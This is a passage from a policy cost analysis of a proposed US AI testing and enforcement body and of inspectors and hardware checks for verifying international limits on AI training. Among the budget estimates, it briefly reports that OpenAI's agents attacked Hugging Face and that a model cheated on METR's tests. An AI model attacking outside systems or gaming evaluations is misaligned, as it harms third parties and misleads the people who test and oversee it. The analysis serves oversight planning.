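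A public unit would need investigators on standby because incidents are unpredictable. Twelve investigators could form two teams of six and would cost about $6 million a year, at $530,000 each with everything included. If each team took three months per investigation, the unit could complete eight a year. It would have spare time in a quiet year but fall behind in one like 2026, when several developers had incidents within months of each other.

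Enforcement needs lawyers as well as engineers. Three contested investigations would occupy 24 people, at the eight per case assumed in the earlier estimate for the AI Office. Another 16 could write rules, request information and follow up on late replies. At the same rate per person, those 40 posts would cost $21 million, which is probably a slight overestimate because lawyers use less computing than engineers.

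| Function | Technical and legal posts | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan work, rebuilt from IFP | 149 | $79 million |
| Embedded teams at six companies | 36 | $19 million |
| Incident investigation | 12 | $6 million |
| Enforcement | 40 | $21 million |
| **Total** | **237** | **$125 million** |

With support staff, the total would be about 276 people, slightly more than the British institute had in August 2025. If each of the 237 received $300,000 more and the testers had ten times the computing, the cost would rise to $244 million, about what Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal 2026. The numbers of investigators and enforcers are assumptions, and doubling both would add $28 million at government pay.

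Congress could fund this directly, but IFP also lists sources that the administration could use without a larger appropriation. The main one is NIST's account for research and services, which held about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, roughly 70 per cent of it flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money away from NIST's laboratories, on top of the 42 per cent cut to the account that the administration wants.

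The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time costs, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It would be better suited to buying computers than paying salaries. A proposed NIST Foundation could accept private donations for fellowships and partnerships. If AI companies donated, however, they would be helping to pay the people who test their models.

Even with the money, hiring would take time. From 2023 to August 2025, the British institute grew by roughly ten people a month. At that rate, CAISSI would need about a year to grow from 50 people to the 173 in the rebuilt estimate, and nearly another year to reach 276.

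### Outside auditors

One alternative to a larger public body is the accord, in which companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and who should pay is unsettled. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC.

According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, while nonprofits would use their own funds in pilots. Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports their concern.

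Donations avoid that conflict. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, seven times CAISSI's annual appropriation. The commitments may cover several years, but they show that private evaluators can raise large sums without taking money from developers. However, donors can change their minds, and voters cannot remove them.

Private auditors would still need public overseers. Transformer reports that the draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the centre license independent verification organisations and require frontier companies to hire one. Companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. If six companies each had six auditors, rechecking a fifth of their work would take about seven people. Another eight could license auditors, look for conflicts of interest and receive findings too sensitive to publish. Those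 15 posts would cost about $8 million a year.

Even if private auditors do all the testing, the government would need $29 million once the 40 enforcement posts are included, nearly three times the centre's appropriation. Auditors can reduce the number of public testers, but the government still needs engineers who can judge the quality of the audits.

### State laws, fees and automated tests

State audit laws, the approach associated with Illinois and California, can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A state attorney general can sue over a missing report without much technical help, but would need specialists to judge whether an audit overlooked a dangerous capability. Ten reviewers in each of two states would cost about $11 million a year. Both teams would read reports on the same models and compete with the federal government for recruits. The two states could share one panel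 for half that cost, although each would still need lawyers to bring cases under its own law.

User fees would shift the cost to developers without reducing the number of staff. Dividing $125 million equally among the six companies that signed the accord gives about $21 million each. OpenAI's share would be about 0.16 per cent of its revenue, which The Decoder's figure for stock-based pay (46.2 per cent of revenue) implies is about $13 billion. An equal split would be a heavier burden for a small developer, while a fee based on revenue would require someone to check the accounts. Congress would also have to let the office spend the money. The NRC's experience shows that companies that pay the fees gain an interest in a smaller regulator.

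Automating half the work of the 39 people who monitor AI and run tests would save the centre about $10 million a year, or 13 per cent of the rebuilt budget. Automation would not reduce the larger cost of developing tests, at least until AI systems can design reliable tests of other AI systems.

People also have to interpret the results. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, a choice that an automated score would have hidden. IFP expects evaluators to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether the model solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Automation therefore works best for repeating an established test on each new model, while staff investigate surprising results.

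### Would more testing slow releases?

Critics of a larger testing body fear that it would delay useful products. The cost of delay can be large compared with the cost of testing. If a new model would raise OpenAI's $13 billion in annual revenue by 10 per cent, a month's delay would postpone about $108 million of revenue, almost as much as the $125 million a year for all the functions above. Customers would also wait longer for the model's benefits, including help finding flaws in their own software.

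Hiring more testers can either shorten or lengthen delays. A larger staff can finish a fixed set of tests sooner. Suppose a thorough examination takes 300 person-days of work. Five people would need 60 working days, while 15 could finish in 20 if they can divide the tasks. That would fit within the 30 days that the June executive order allows. But a larger office may also add tests, and each new test can reveal a problem that takes time to fix.

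Embedded evaluators could avoid much of the delay by working while the company trains the model. OpenAI plans to let METR examine its largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If evaluators find a problem during training, the company can fix it before it is under pressure to meet a launch date.

People also disagree about whether delay is bad. Trump does not want to impede the industry's growth, while Amodei called in September for slower development of advanced AI. Those who agree with Amodei may value a few weeks of testing before release for the delay itself. Those who agree with Trump would want the tests to catch enough serious flaws to justify the wait, and neither the centre nor the British institute has published the figures needed to judge whether they do.

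### Money without authority

Transformer objects instead that raising the centre's budget, even to the British level, might not give it the authority to do its job. The centre played only a marginal part in the decisions on Mythos, which supports this objection.

This objection applies mainly to the $19 million for embedded government teams and the $21 million for enforcement, which together make up about a third of the $125 million. Unless Congress also passed binding rules, that money would be badly spent, because a company could make the evaluators leave and the enforcers would have nothing to enforce. The objection applies less to testing, since testers can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission and developers already cooperate with some other tests.

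The remaining $85 million could still pay for findings that nobody uses, as happened with some of the centre's work in 2026. A legal duty to publish a summary, or to answer the centre's findings in writing before a release, would cost very little and make the findings harder to ignore. But binding powers would not supply the staff, as the AI Office's slow hiring shows.

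## What verifying limits on AI training would cost

Testing a finished model cannot show whether another company or country is secretly training a larger one. If governments agreed to limit training, they would need people and equipment to check compliance. The $125 million estimated for testing and enforcement would not pay for them.

### Who is asking for it

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort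 to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the request, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request is to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one now.

The employees went to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Each company would want proof that the others had slowed too.

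The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are discussing something less ambitious than limits on training. In late September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, but he did not mention a limit on training.

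A warning channel would be cheap. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and would probably need some dedicated technical staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, so keeping two on duty would take about ten. At the $350,000 per post used earlier, that would cost about $3.5 million a year.

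It is unclear whether any government has paid for research on verifying training limits. The published figures for CAISSI, the British institute and the European AI Office show no money for it, but they are not detailed enough to rule it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, found that most of the technical problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. The exceptions it lists are philanthropic grants of $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025, though the 2025 money was not only for verification. The British institute has at least tried one relevant technology, in a pilot with Anthropic that ran confidential safety tests on secured hardware.

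### A limit on paper

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025, and requires approval for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues describe these limits as guesses.

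The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 reaches the lower threshold in about a week:

10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 625,000 seconds

The same cluster would take a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach the banned level. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore have to wait that long or use a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect.

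*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) divides verification into three tasks: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic. A budget has to cover every way of cheating, because a cheat will choose the one that inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a banned run in a declared data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre. A rational cheat will build a secret one, and hiring more inspectors for the declared sites will not improve the chance of finding it.

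### Finding the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country has 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners must give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the move.

Keeping the register mainly takes clerks and auditors. Finding chips that a country has left off it is harder. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. To find smaller sites, national authorities would have to search sales records and question technicians while foreign inspectors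 watched.

New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory to its data centre. That would still be a much larger operation than the Bureau of Industry and Security's end-use checks.

### Checking what the chips did

An inspector who finds a chip in the right place does not know what it has computed. Having chips log their own computations would require the fewest people to check this. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of the code and data behind each result.

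Today's chips are not secure enough to be used for verifying limits on AI training. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the relevant security features. China would also have to trust chips that American companies designed. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, expect that developing features that resist a hostile state would take two to five years. Supplying new chips with those features might take another four years, though they are optimistic that owners could retrofit old chips in one or two. Baker and colleagues calculate that if owners had to replace insecure chips instead, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is about 500 times what Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal 2026.

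Inspectors could instead attach devices to existing chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, sensors would measure power use, and analysts would compare both with the job the developer declared. Precise checks might need one device per chip, and 4 million devices would cost $2 billion at an assumed $500 each, including installation. Using one device per rack of 72 chips would reduce the cost to about $28 million, but a developer could then hide more work within the margin of error. Neither the taps nor the sensors are ready. The strongest taps require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and researchers have not finished the software that would interpret the readings.

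Inspectors can get a third kind of evidence by repeating parts of the training. The developer keeps its code, data and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors re-run random segments on chips they trust and check that the results roughly match those declared. They need to repeat only a small part of the work. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, re-running 300 random segments gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would cost $30 million at the price above. However, a developer might forge records that pass this check, and the tests for detecting forgeries are incomplete.

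### Asking the people involved

Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence to be available soonest, because they need little new technology. These methods work because a large training project involves many people and is hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could privately read some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly, so that a government could not easily silence them.

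Interviews would also be cheap. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Interviewing 10,000 of them once a year, at one day of staff time each, would take 45 full-time staff and cost $16 million.

Nobody knows how reliable these methods would be. A government could limit a secret project to a few closely watched loyalists, and fewer people would know about it if AI systems did more of the research. Intelligence agencies could look for such a project without the other side's cooperation, but their budgets are secret. Countries with weak intelligence agencies would have to trust the United States or China to catch the other.

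### How many inspectors

The staff needed for on-site inspections follows from a simple formula:

Inspectors = sites × inspection days per site ÷ field days per inspector

If each of 100 sites needed 150 inspector-days a year and each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, verification would require 150 inspectors. Adding two support staff per inspector would bring the total to 450 people and cost about $158 million a year at $350,000 per post.

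All three inputs are assumptions, and figures from older inspectorates provide alternatives. The IAEA averages about 17.5 field days a year per member of its safeguards staff, including office staff, whereas the example uses 33. It spends an average of 11 days a year at each site. Before its recent cuts, the NRC required 2,012 hours of inspection a year at a typical two-reactor plant, or 252 eight-hour days. Keeping one inspector on site at all hours would take 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year.

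The number of sites depends on the smallest cluster the agreement covers. The table shows the largest possible number of sites, which is 4 million chips divided by the minimum cluster size. Each row changes only one part of the example.

| Change to the example | People | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | $158 million |
| IAEA field days per employee | 857 | $300 million |
| 11 days per site (IAEA average) | 33 | $12 million |
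| 252 days per site (NRC) | 756 | $265 million |
| One inspector always present | 3,285 | $1.15 billion |
| 40 sites (100,000 chips or more) | 180 | $63 million |
| 400 sites (10,000 chips or more) | 1,800 | $630 million |
| 4,000 sites (1,000 chips or more) | 18,000 | $6.3 billion |

The cost depends most on the number of sites. At the draft's threshold of more than 16 chips, the same 4 million chips could fill about 235,000 clusters, and inspecting each for only 11 days would cost about $27 billion a year, so the draft requires countries to move chips to fewer sites. The site numbers are too high because many clusters are far larger than the minimum, but the total of 4 million chips is too low, since Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023 alone and the world now has many more.

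Using the IAEA's figures for both days and staff, inspecting 400 sites would take about 250 people and $88 million a year. With the NRC's 252 days instead, it would take about 5,750 people and $2.0 billion a year, more than ten times what the IAEA proposed to spend from dues on verification in 2026. The MIRI draft is closer to the higher figure because it gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. It also requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each medium-sized training run in person. If the two countries inspected every site separately, the cost would double.

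Recruitment would take longer than the draft allows. Hiring 450 people at the British institute's pace of about ten a month would take almost four years, but the draft gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate their chips. Chemical weapons inspectors reached Damascus within days of the decision to send them, but their agency already employed them.

Funding for the draft's shared inspectorate would also be fragile. It would come from the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, which have both increasingly paid their IAEA dues late.

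### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA monitors about 1,300 sites, and uranium in a sealed cask stays unchanged between inspections. There are millions of AI chips, and the same chip can switch from running a model for customers to training a new one within a day. Seals would therefore work only for chips that owners had switched off. Checking chips in use requires the sensors, records and re-runs described above, none of which has the decades of testing behind the IAEA's methods.

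Better software has also cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year, according to research cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a limit set at 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 40 after five years to restrain the same capability, and a limit of 16 would have to fall below one chip after three years. Each reduction would bring in more sites, so the cost of inspection would rise even if nobody bought another chip. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would also ban research on better training methods, which would mean monitoring researchers as well as machines.

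Company secrets are harder to protect during an AI inspection than during a nuclear one. An inspector can count fuel assemblies without learning how to build a reactor, but anyone who copies a set of model weights has the product itself. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the facility. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors supply and secure special computing clusters, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. The clusters might output only "pass" or "fail". If human auditors need to see more, they could volunteer to work in physical isolation, an idea that Baker and colleagues take from a 2025 Oxford report on verification by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues. Both sides would then need their own guards and technicians, which the inspector calculation does not include.

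### Unworkable, unnecessary or unwise

A determined state might defeat any one of these methods by, for example, hiding a data centre underground, spreading training over many small clusters, or exploiting a flaw in the chips. Baker and colleagues accept that each method has weaknesses but argue that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. If interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a project, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. The chances are not fully independent, though, because a small, well-guarded team could escape all three.

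Their better argument is that verification only has to last long enough for others to prepare defences. They concede that it probably cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely as chips and software improve, but it could still cover the newest and largest projects for that long. The evidence supports this narrower aim more than it supports MIRI's plan for a halt that might last decades, which also depends on the research ban working.

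Another objection is that an agreement may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights, as Scher and Thiergart note. But that lead looks insecure, because chips are being smuggled and Chinese open-weight models are only a short time behind on cyber tasks.

Whether verification is wise depends on what it enforces. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead and useful AI, risk leaks, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, and that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Readers who think extinction is much less likely have little reason to accept that trade. But the same tools could enforce a milder rule, such as requiring safety tests before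 a model's wide release. Baker and colleagues add that these tools might let American companies sell chips to countries that export controls now exclude, because the seller could check how the buyer used the chips.

The political obstacle may be the largest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as relations between the two countries allow, VOA reports. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to refuse a limit. Scher and colleagues also see no political will for their treaty yet and suggest starting with transparency measures.

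Research on verification tools can proceed before there is a treaty, and a few million dollars a year would be a large increase over the grants known in early 2025. If governments postpone this research until they have agreed on a limit, they will have to rely mainly on informants, interviews and spies for the first few years.
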